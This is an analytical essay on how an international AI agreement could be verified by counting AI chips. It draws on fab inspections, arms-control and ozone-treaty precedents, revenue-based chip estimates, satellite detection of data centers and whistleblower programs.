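The state would first list its plants. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of fabs making cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide in 2024. The list would need to include packaging plants and every fab able to make advanced dies, even one that currently makes only phone processors, because a fab can switch products.

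Inspectors would then check that each plant was laid out as the state claimed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this for nuclear plants. It visits them during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. In a fab, inspectors would look for every door, loading dock and storeroom through which wafers could leave.

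Counting could start with the blank wafers. Manufacturers usually mark each wafer with a code, and the fab's software tracks it through roughly three months of processing. Inspectors could record the codes as wafers enter and leave the fab, without observing the hundreds of steps in between. They would also need to know which wafers carried AI dies. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from smartphone chips by their large memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. But wafers leave the fab before high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is attached, so inspectors would have to go by the size and layout of the dies.

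The next table shows production for one hypothetical year, assuming 60 dies per wafer, with two dies and eight memory stacks per chip.

| What inspectors count | Number | How they could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 10,000 finished wafers | 600,000 | Wafer codes recorded at the fab's entrance and exit |
| Dies that fail testing | 180,000 | Retest a sample of the rejects |
| Good dies sent to packaging | 420,000 | Compare with what the packaging plant received |
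| Good dies still in storage | 20,000 | Count them |
| Packages started | 200,000 | Compare with the 1.6 million memory stacks used |
| Packages that fail | 4,000 | See the failed packages |
| Finished chips | 196,000 | Record their serial numbers |

A plant that wanted to hide 16,000 finished chips could claim that 20,000 packages had failed when only 4,000 had. Inspectors would ask to see all 20,000, and the plant would be 16,000 short. This check works only if the plant has to keep its scrap until inspectors have counted it. The draft treaty has such a rule for finished chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission.

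Rejected dies need the same treatment, because some faulty dies are still usable. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing units switched on, which lets it use dies with a few defects. A state could switch off more units in dies too poor for its commercial product and build weaker chips that didn't appear in any record. In the example, it would have 180,000 rejects to choose from.

Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, using inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees, as highly feasible within a year. They assume that governments around the world want an agreement about as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11 attacks. They are therefore judging whether inspectors could do the work once the plants were open to them, not predicting that TSMC or SMIC would let them in.

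An agreement might ask inspectors to do more than count chips. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could confirm that a fab made only authorized designs or stayed below a production limit. Checking designs would be more intrusive than counting. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country review the design under strict security, and that inspectors then test a few randomly chosen chips to see whether they match it.

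### Following the chips after they leave

Once the serial numbers are on record, inspectors don't have to visit every chip. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. They note that chips made before monitoring began would be a problem.

Random checks can find a large diversion quickly. Suppose inspectors have 1,000,000 serial numbers from the factory, and the state has moved 50,000 of the chips to a secret data center. If the inspectors choose 100 numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is

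1 − (1 − share missing)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If only 1,000 chips were missing, the same sample would find one of them about 10% of the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this weakness is acceptable because a data center that can train a frontier model needs many chips, so random audits would probably catch a diversion large enough to matter.

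Under the same proposal, the last recorded owner would be responsible for a missing chip. Every company in the chain would then have a reason to check its customers. That would help against smugglers, but not much against a government that had ordered the diversion.

A state could also try to fool the inspectors. It might show them a fake chip with a hidden chip's serial number, or show them the same chips at two sites on different days. Inspectors could prevent the second trick by visiting several sites at once and sealing the servers they had checked. To expose fakes, they would need identification that is hard to copy. Some chips, including the H100, already contain a secret digital key that could serve this purpose, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against a government with physical access to the chip.

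Inspectors could also pick chips in a data center and look for their serial numbers in the factory records. A chip with no entry would mean that the state had an undeclared plant or supplier.

Keeping track of the chips would take considerable work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that companies make millions of AI chips a year, that the chips are easy to carry, and that a registry nobody checked regularly would risk becoming "symbolic rather than operational".

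### The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty permitted and whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. The United States wanted to be sure that no SS-20s were leaving the plant as SS-25s.

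For thirteen years, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They stayed outside, where they watched the gates and the perimeter and measured vehicles big enough to carry a relevant missile. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could also weigh these vehicles and in some cases X-ray them. Up to eight times a year, the Americans could have a missile canister opened.

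The Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned. Hercules no longer made them, so the Soviets had little to discover there. Their presence made the arrangement reciprocal, which probably helped the Soviet Union accept American inspectors at Votkinsk.

The INF Treaty allowed none of the missiles it covered, so the START I treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, is a closer precedent for counting chips. START I kept the American inspectors at the Votkinsk plant, but their purpose was now to count the mobile missiles coming out, which Russia was allowed to have. Each missile also had a unique identifier, so that inspectors could recognize it later at its base. Both proposals for AI resemble this method of counting at the gate, recording a number, and checking a sample in the field.

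Russia ended the arrangement when START I expired in December 2009. By then American inspectors were watching a working Russian plant, but Russia had no inspectors at a comparable American one. Its successor, New START, kept the unique identifiers and required 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its plant, but it had no permanent inspectors there. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds New START's small number of structured inspections a suggestive model for data centers. The treaty would be a weaker model for a chip factory, because the producer supplied the count of new missiles.

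Two powerful producers accepted foreign inspectors at their plants, for more than 20 years in the case of Votkinsk. But a missile stage is far easier to count from outside than a chip. The state in the earlier example needs about 3,300 wafers to make the 50,000 chips it hides. A standard shipping box holds 25 wafers, so the wafers would fill about 130 boxes. Those boxes would fit in one truck, so an inspector at a fab's gate would have to look inside every van.

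### Nuclear material and the states that exempted themselves

Nuclear accounting is closer to chip counting in its methods. A plant's operator reports a balance of its uranium or plutonium, much like the yearly balance for chips. IAEA inspectors check the records, weigh containers, take samples and put seals and cameras on stored material. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 facilities under this kind of monitoring, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chips would be easier to track in one respect, because inspectors can count them one by one instead of measuring powders and liquids, some of which stick to the pipes.

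*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how these methods could apply to AI chips. Data centers and storage sites would report their chips, inspectors would look for undeclared ones, cameras would watch for diversion, and special facilities would destroy worn-out chips. The plan has at least five layers of defense against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, and the paper tentatively calls it highly reliable.

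The countries that accept full nuclear accounting are mostly those without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty, although their production mattered most.

In the 1960s, countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American nuclear facilities to inspection too, except those with "direct national security significance". The other four nuclear-weapon states later made their own offers, and China's agreement took effect in 1989. Each government decides which facilities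 to offer, and the IAEA, with its limited budget, inspects only a few of them.

If producers of AI chips made the same kind of offer, the United States might open a commercial packaging line in Arizona to inspectors and keep a classified one closed. China might open a fab that makes chips for Alibaba and keep one that supplies the military closed. Inspectors could count every chip at the open plants and still miss 50,000 made at the closed ones. Such an offer would reduce the complaint about unequal treatment, but it wouldn't solve the problem of checking a producer.

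### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to equal treatment. It has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and the same rules cover all of them. Scher and colleagues mention the 97 former chemical weapons factories that members have declared. Members have since verifiably destroyed most of these factories. The convention's rules on ordinary industry are more relevant to AI chips, since a fab is a commercial plant that would keep operating.

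Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, along with many other plants that make organic chemicals and could be converted to make chemical weapons. They report yearly totals for the most sensitive chemicals. Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, including at private companies in the United States and China. Inspectors compare each plant with its declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals.

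On these visits, the inspectors give most types of plant five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours. That may be long enough to see that a pesticide plant isn't set up to make nerve gas, but it wouldn't be long enough to establish how many dies a fab made in a year.

The United States also kept some exceptions. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply, but it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. American industrial plants didn't receive their first inspectors until 2000. The convention also allows any member to demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to any site in another member state. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years.

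The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some support to both sides of the argument. Powerful states opened private factories to foreign inspectors under rules that applied to every member, and the American chemical industry supported the convention. But the United States, the most powerful member, also gave its president the power to refuse an inspection, and a state that was hiding AI chips would probably use a similar power.

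### Trade secrets and sabotage

TSMC's manufacturing methods are among the world's most valuable trade secrets, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has spent years trying to catch up. If Chinese inspectors walked through a TSMC fab, they might learn things worth more to China than the chip count.

Inspectors who stayed at the entrances and exits would learn much less. Fabs already let engineers from equipment companies such as ASML work inside them, under contracts that restrict what the engineers may take away. A fab could also cover equipment and turn off screens during a visit, as the OPCW allows companies to do if they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

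The count itself would still be sensitive. From the number of wafers that TSMC makes for Nvidia and the share of dies that fail, a competitor could learn a good deal about Nvidia's costs. Inspectors could keep the detailed figures in a secure room at the plant and send out only the number of finished chips and any discrepancy. SMIC might instead worry about export controls. Inspectors in its fabs would see which foreign machines it uses, and the United States could use that information to tighten the controls.

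Sabotage is a more serious risk in a fab than it was at a missile plant's gate. In January 2019, a bad batch of a light-sensitive chemical forced TSMC to scrap many wafers and cut its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. That was an accident, but a hostile inspector might try to cause similar damage on purpose. Monitoring cameras and sensors could also contain hidden transmitters or give hackers a way into the factory's network.

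Inspectors can also avoid contaminating the clean rooms by staying outside them. The host could examine the monitoring equipment before installation, as both sides did under the INF Treaty, and keep it off the factory's network. But if the host controlled the equipment completely, it could falsify the readings. To guard against this, the two sides could agree on a simple design, buy several identical copies and let each side pick some at random to take apart.

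Some also fear that an inventory of plants and data centers would serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that this danger didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The objection is even weaker for fabs, because their locations are public.

### A rival's inspectors in an ally's fab

Inspectors counting American chips in 2026 would mostly have to work in Taiwan. Washington could agree to this in a treaty, but Taiwan seems very unlikely to admit Chinese government inspectors to its most important factories, given Beijing's claim to the island.

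The INF Treaty is a partial precedent for American allies accepting a rival's inspectors. The United States had based missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and all five agreed to let Soviet inspectors onto the bases. But those inspectors came to see American weapons, and the host countries weren't exposing their own companies' secrets. The Soviet Union also had no territorial claim on the host countries, as China does on Taiwan.

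Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and is open to routine and challenge inspections, which it could do without signing the agreement. The inspectors at TSMC might then come from countries that both Beijing and Taipei could accept, such as Switzerland or Singapore. China would have to trust them to count the largest share of American chips. In return, it might ask to send its own inspectors to the plants in Arizona, which the United States could allow without consulting Taiwan.

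### Plants that nobody declares

Counting chips at declared plants is of little use if the state also has an undeclared one. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today, because the necessary factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also think a secret supply chain would be very hard to build. An advanced fab takes years to construct and uses enormous amounts of electricity and water, and satellite images can help detect new ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also proposes using satellites and electricity meters to help confirm that a state has shut down a fab it promised to close.

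This may change if dangerous models can be built with less computing. An agreement would then have to control smaller numbers of chips, which a smaller or less advanced fab could make. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a fab would still be easier to find than the small data center that used its chips, so the search for data centers would fail first.

A state might not need a secret building. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. The buildings were visible, but their owner and purpose were less clear. A state could also make AI dies in a declared fab and pass them off as phone processors. That would require a different set of masks, the patterned plates used to project a chip's design onto the wafer. An expert in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing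 an existing chip's masks normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. Inspectors could ask for those records and examine a few wafers from every product line.

Packaging plants are smaller than fabs and use less power, so a state could hide one more easily. But a secret packaging plant would still need dies, and inspectors at the fabs would notice that dies had left and never arrived at a declared plant. This is a good reason to count at both fabs and packaging plants.

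### Unequal burdens

At first, inspecting the production of American chips would disrupt companies in Taiwan and South Korea more than American ones. China, by contrast, would have to let inspectors into SMIC, Huawei and the country's new memory plants. The Chinese government regards these as central to its security, even though they still make few AI chips by American standards.

Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a bad deal, since they would reveal their industry's weaknesses to the country trying to hold it back. American officials could reasonably object that the United States has far more chips to declare, so it would give China the more valuable figures.

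The draft treaty's rule that untracked plants must stop production would also hurt China and the United States differently. China would lose nearly all its domestic supply if SMIC refused inspectors, while if Taiwan refused them, the United States would lose most of its supply because of another government's decision. Scher and colleagues mention banning all new AI chips as an alternative. A ban would be simpler to check but would give up the benefits of using the chips, and they don't recommend it as long as monitoring is possible.

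Negotiators can make burdens look more equal than they are. The 1987 list included Magna, although the plant had stopped making the missile in question. The United States and China could likewise agree on equal numbers of plants and inspectors, adding a less important American plant if they needed one to match. The end of monitoring at Votkinsk suggests that the burdens have to keep looking equal. An arrangement that is balanced in 2027 might look one-sided by 2030 if production has moved or grown.

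### What American and Chinese researchers propose

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a group that includes Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks. They describe three complementary approaches, based respectively on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and want research on verification tools that both countries could trust.

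They are cautious about how soon any of this could work. Some of the mechanisms they discuss are more mature than others, and they say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, with an estimate of under a year for fab inspections, but the two views are compatible. Technicians could learn to count wafers in a few months, while persuading a government and its most valuable company to admit them could take much longer. The involvement of Chinese authors shows that researchers in both countries are willing to work on the question together, though it doesn't commit either government to anything.

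The official talks are less advanced. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue*, written after the leaders' Beijing summit in May 2026, warns that competition over chips and military applications leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to disputes over access, verification and security. A proposal to put inspectors in fabs would raise all three issues. A trial at one older packaging plant in each country would be easier to accept because it would expose few secrets. The two governments could also learn whether their inspectors arrive at the same number of chips from the same boxes of dies.

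## The case for evidence that does not pass through the government

Inspectors can enter a chip factory only if the government lets them in. But a producer state can't withhold all the evidence about its chips. Its chipmakers may publish their revenue, satellites can photograph its data centers, and its engineers may talk. Outsiders have used this kind of evidence before to expose an inaccurate production figure under a treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer.

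### How air samples exposed unreported CFC-11

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production by 2010, and each reports its yearly production to a UN secretariat. According to those reports, world production had been close to zero since 2006. Any CFC-11 still reaching the air should have come from old foam and equipment, and the amount should have fallen each year.

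*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements of air at remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after 2012. The researchers calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5,000 either way.

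Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. Air circulation in the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, had changed during those years. This could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but it couldn't explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to release its gas about twice as fast as 15 years earlier. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals that come largely from eastern Asia.

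Earlier measurements could not show which country the CFC-11 was coming from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) identified the country in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* because they used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the pollution had traveled (Dialogue Earth) and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because the monitoring networks are poor at detecting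 regional emissions (The Conversation, 2019).

According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already investigated on the ground and reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level.

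The main attraction of this kind of evidence is that none of the scientists needed China's permission. But they took more than five years to find the source. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect factories that were breaking its own laws, and it might have responded differently if it had ordered the production itself. The measurements captured only the gas that escaped. Nature Asia said further investigation was needed to determine how much CFC-11 the factories had made, since foam holds much of the gas for years.

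CFC-11 was almost ideal for this purpose because it lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so a station can measure it far from the factory. But an AI chip stays where somebody puts it, and its heat looks the same as any other machine's.

Chip factories release some long-lived gases because they use fluorine compounds to etch wafers and clean equipment. But makers of phone processors, memory and display panels use the same gases, and factories destroy much of what they use before it reaches the air. AI chips took only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so air samples couldn't reveal whether a country had made an extra 50,000 AI chips. A verifier has to start with less direct evidence, such as a chipmaker's accounts.

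### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely says how many AI chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the company's revenue. It first isolates the revenue from chips. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $115.3 billion in data center revenue, of which $102.3 billion came from computing and the rest from networking equipment. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of the computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

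It then divides this revenue among the chips, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that fiscal year.

Prices are harder to establish, because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list and large customers negotiate. Some customers also buy whole servers, so their bills include other parts. From press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Epoch AI estimates that a B200 in its most common form costs $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing $11 billion by those prices gives about 260,000 to 330,000 chips for the quarter.

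Each step involves a range, so Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. It publishes the median result, with an interval that covers the middle 90% of results.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that allowed a test of the method. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation, such as the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips, both excluding China.

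| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The total is close because the two errors nearly cancel. Epoch AI thinks it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, or set its Blackwell prices too high. The chip counts depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI's breakdown gives Hopper chips about $126 billion in revenue, which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each but 5 million at $25,000.

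This tested Epoch AI's arithmetic but not Nvidia's honesty, since Nvidia supplied both the revenue and the chip count. The method is still useful to a verifier because Nvidia's total revenue includes sales to every buyer, so a classified government purchase would normally be in the total even if nobody outside knew about it. To hide 50,000 B200s, the US government would have to get Nvidia to leave out the payment or record it as something else.

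Hiding a sale of 50,000 chips might not be difficult. They would cost about $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion, less than 2% of the $111 billion that Nvidia earned from computing in the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia could record the sale as networking equipment, which made up 18% of its data center revenue in one recent quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for Blackwell was off by about 460,000 chips without any deception, so it could hardly have revealed another 50,000.

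A verifier would also have to work out how many of the chips were in the United States. Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies that own them and doesn't track where they are, and American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

### Why Huawei is harder to estimate than Nvidia

Nvidia has to tell its shareholders how much it earns from data centers. Huawei has no outside shareholders and doesn't say how much it earns from Ascend chips, so Epoch AI can't estimate the number of chips from revenue as it does for Nvidia. Instead, it compares other organizations' estimates. For 2025, the investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000 Ascend chips, SemiAnalysis about 805,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. Epoch AI suspects that the department was counting only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI's own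 best estimate is about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail than the others.

Epoch AI converts this into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The range is this narrow only because Epoch AI has already decided which analyst to believe. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all of Huawei's production, the true number would be far below the range.

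The difficulty with Huawei is not simply that it is Chinese, since Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer of AI chips that is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, publishes more exact figures than Nvidia does. According to its annual report for 2025, Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds and sold 117,436, so outsiders can see that it made about 10,000 more than it sold. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices from the sales figure and estimates that the remaining 110,200 or so were AI chips for data centers.

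Not all American companies disclose as much as Nvidia. AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts, so for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips brought in between 25% and 40% of AMD's data center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

### Accounts under the host state's law

Auditors make it harder for a company to invent its figures, because they compare its books with bank records, contracts and warehouse stocks. But they work under the law of the country being checked. American law lets the government excuse a company from accurate bookkeeping on national security grounds, and Chinese securities rules let listed companies leave out state secrets. If Cambricon stopped publishing its production figures at Beijing's request, outsiders would notice that they were missing but couldn't replace them.

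Foreign regulators can sometimes inspect the records behind a company's published accounts. For more than a decade, Beijing refused to let the US audit regulator inspect the work of Chinese auditors, partly for reasons of secrecy. It gave way in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and US inspectors examined the files in Hong Kong. This shows that China will open some company records to a rival when refusing would do it enough harm. But the arrangement covers only companies that raise money in the United States, which neither Huawei nor Cambricon does.

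Baker and colleagues place financial audits and satellite images among the methods that can supplement stronger checks but not replace them. They say documents can be forged, although forgery becomes riskier if employees have a safe way to report it.

### What a data center looks like from outside

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat and needs equipment to remove that heat. Analysts look for this equipment in satellite images because the building itself may resemble a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the signs change with the size of the site.

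| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power use | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor units | A large share of ordinary commercial buildings |

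A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but cooling them takes a row of towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive visible features.

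The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one experiment, in which the AI researcher Joshua Clymer tested software for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single public study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better.

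Electricity records could help identify data centers in ordinary-looking buildings. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's use barely changes. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, a large hospital or cold store can also have a pattern similar to a data center's.

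Satellites can observe a producer state without its cooperation, but getting power records usually requires it. China's main grid companies belong to the state, so their records would pass through the government. American utilities are mostly private, but they would need the government's permission to give a foreign verifier data on a military site. A state could also generate the power itself and leave no record with a utility. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

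The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem in their 1972 agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defenses. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment against them. An AI agreement could include the same promise. Camouflaging a cooling plant would then be a violation, even if nobody could prove what the plant was cooling.

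Without such a rule, a state could put its cooling equipment underground or inside a factory that already produces a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents this way would be difficult, but say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Vibration sensors might detect fans and compressors in an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Internet traffic is a poor clue because most of the data exchanged during training stays within the data center.

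Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts, 4.5 million have no identified owner, including 1.12 million attributed only to China. They expect that researchers could trace most of these, which would leave about a million. But the 20.2 million comes largely from company revenue and analysts' estimates, so any chips that a producer state had kept out of its companies' accounts would be missing from that total and from the untraced million.

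### Why tracking chips may work better than finding buildings

A state that wanted to use 50,000 hidden chips could put them in one data center using 50 to 70 megawatts, which satellites would have a good chance of finding. It could also spread them over 50 sites with 1,000 chips each, and each site would look much like a supermarket from above.

Scher and Thiergart consider this a serious problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centers, so 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could easily pay the difference. The United States also has at least 100 naval reactors, which can each produce tens of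 megawatts or more without appearing in any utility's records.

The signs also get fainter over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the year before. At that rate, the computing that takes 6 megawatts today would take about 1.5 megawatts in three years.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend concentrating on chips, which pass through a small number of factories, although they would also monitor the construction of data centers. Data centers are hard to find and inefficient to inspect. When they wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than 20% of the power data centers used, so inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time at sites with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks.

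That argument is sound, but a verifier still needs the producer state's cooperation to follow chips from the factory, because doing so requires either the state's own records or inspectors at the gate. If the state refuses both, the verifier has to go back to looking for buildings.

### Chips that are switched off

Cooling towers and power lines indicate how much equipment a site could run, but not how many chips are stored there in boxes. Fifty thousand H200s, built into servers of eight, would take up a little under 1,000 cubic meters without packaging. Stacked three meters high, they would cover slightly more than a tennis court, and storing them would require no unusual power or cooling. A satellite would also have missed the 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s that Nvidia had in 2025, although they appeared in the company's accounts.

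Whether this matters depends on the agreement. If it limits only the use of chips, those in storage break no rule until someone connects them, and building a new data center for them would take many months and be visible to satellites. But a state could avoid building one by replacing ordinary servers in an existing data center with the stored chips. If the agreement limits how many chips a state may own, satellites alone can't check the declaration.

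Even for chips in use, it is hard to estimate a national total from the buildings that house them. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then had to judge what share of all Trainium2 chips were at those campuses, and its first published estimate of the total was 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had just over 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The first estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, even though the sites were large, above ground and partly described by their owner. The correction came from a company statement, which is the kind of evidence a verifier would be trying to do without.

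### Employees who could report a false declaration

People who work with chips may know about them wherever the chips are. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which might expose a violation without new technology. The people who build and run a hidden data center would know about it, and so would the officials who ordered it and the researchers who use it.

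Ordinary whistleblowing rules depend on a government to protect the employee from the employer, but here the government may want the employee to stay silent. Encrypted messages are little help to an engineer whose computer the state has broken into, or who sits in view of a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require the producer state to regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't identify an informant.

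Inside, an employee could read the part of the state's declaration about their own work, on a screen that representatives of the two sides couldn't see. A manager at a packaging plant might read that the plant had finished 200,000 chips and know that it had finished 250,000. The manager could report the discrepancy without revealing anything about how TSMC or SMIC makes chips, because the two governments would have agreed in advance on what employees could discuss. The declaration would need to give figures for each plant, because few employees could tell whether a national total of 950,000 was wrong.

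A state could send only loyal people, or actors, to meet verifiers. Verifiers could try to detect this by checking the visitors' publications and social media, and by asking questions that someone in the job should be able to answer. TSMC alone has about 100,000 employees, so verifiers couldn't meet everyone and would concentrate on the people most likely to have relevant knowledge.

Money could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms an allegation, to discourage false ones. They also mention asylum, which would protect a whistleblower who left the country but not relatives who stayed behind.

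UN weapons inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take the scientists and their families abroad for the interviews. Most of the scientists they asked for private interviews refused, and the inspectors took nobody abroad before the war began in March 2003. Some governments saw the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it turned out to have no active program. People may stay silent because they fear their government, whether or not it has broken an agreement.

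Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors could ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help, but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews would probably work, including for checking claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues are less sure, partly because a state can tell each of its accomplices very little. Their caution seems right for small-scale cheating in a large industry, where most of the people who made the hidden chips would have nothing to report unless they saw the false figure.

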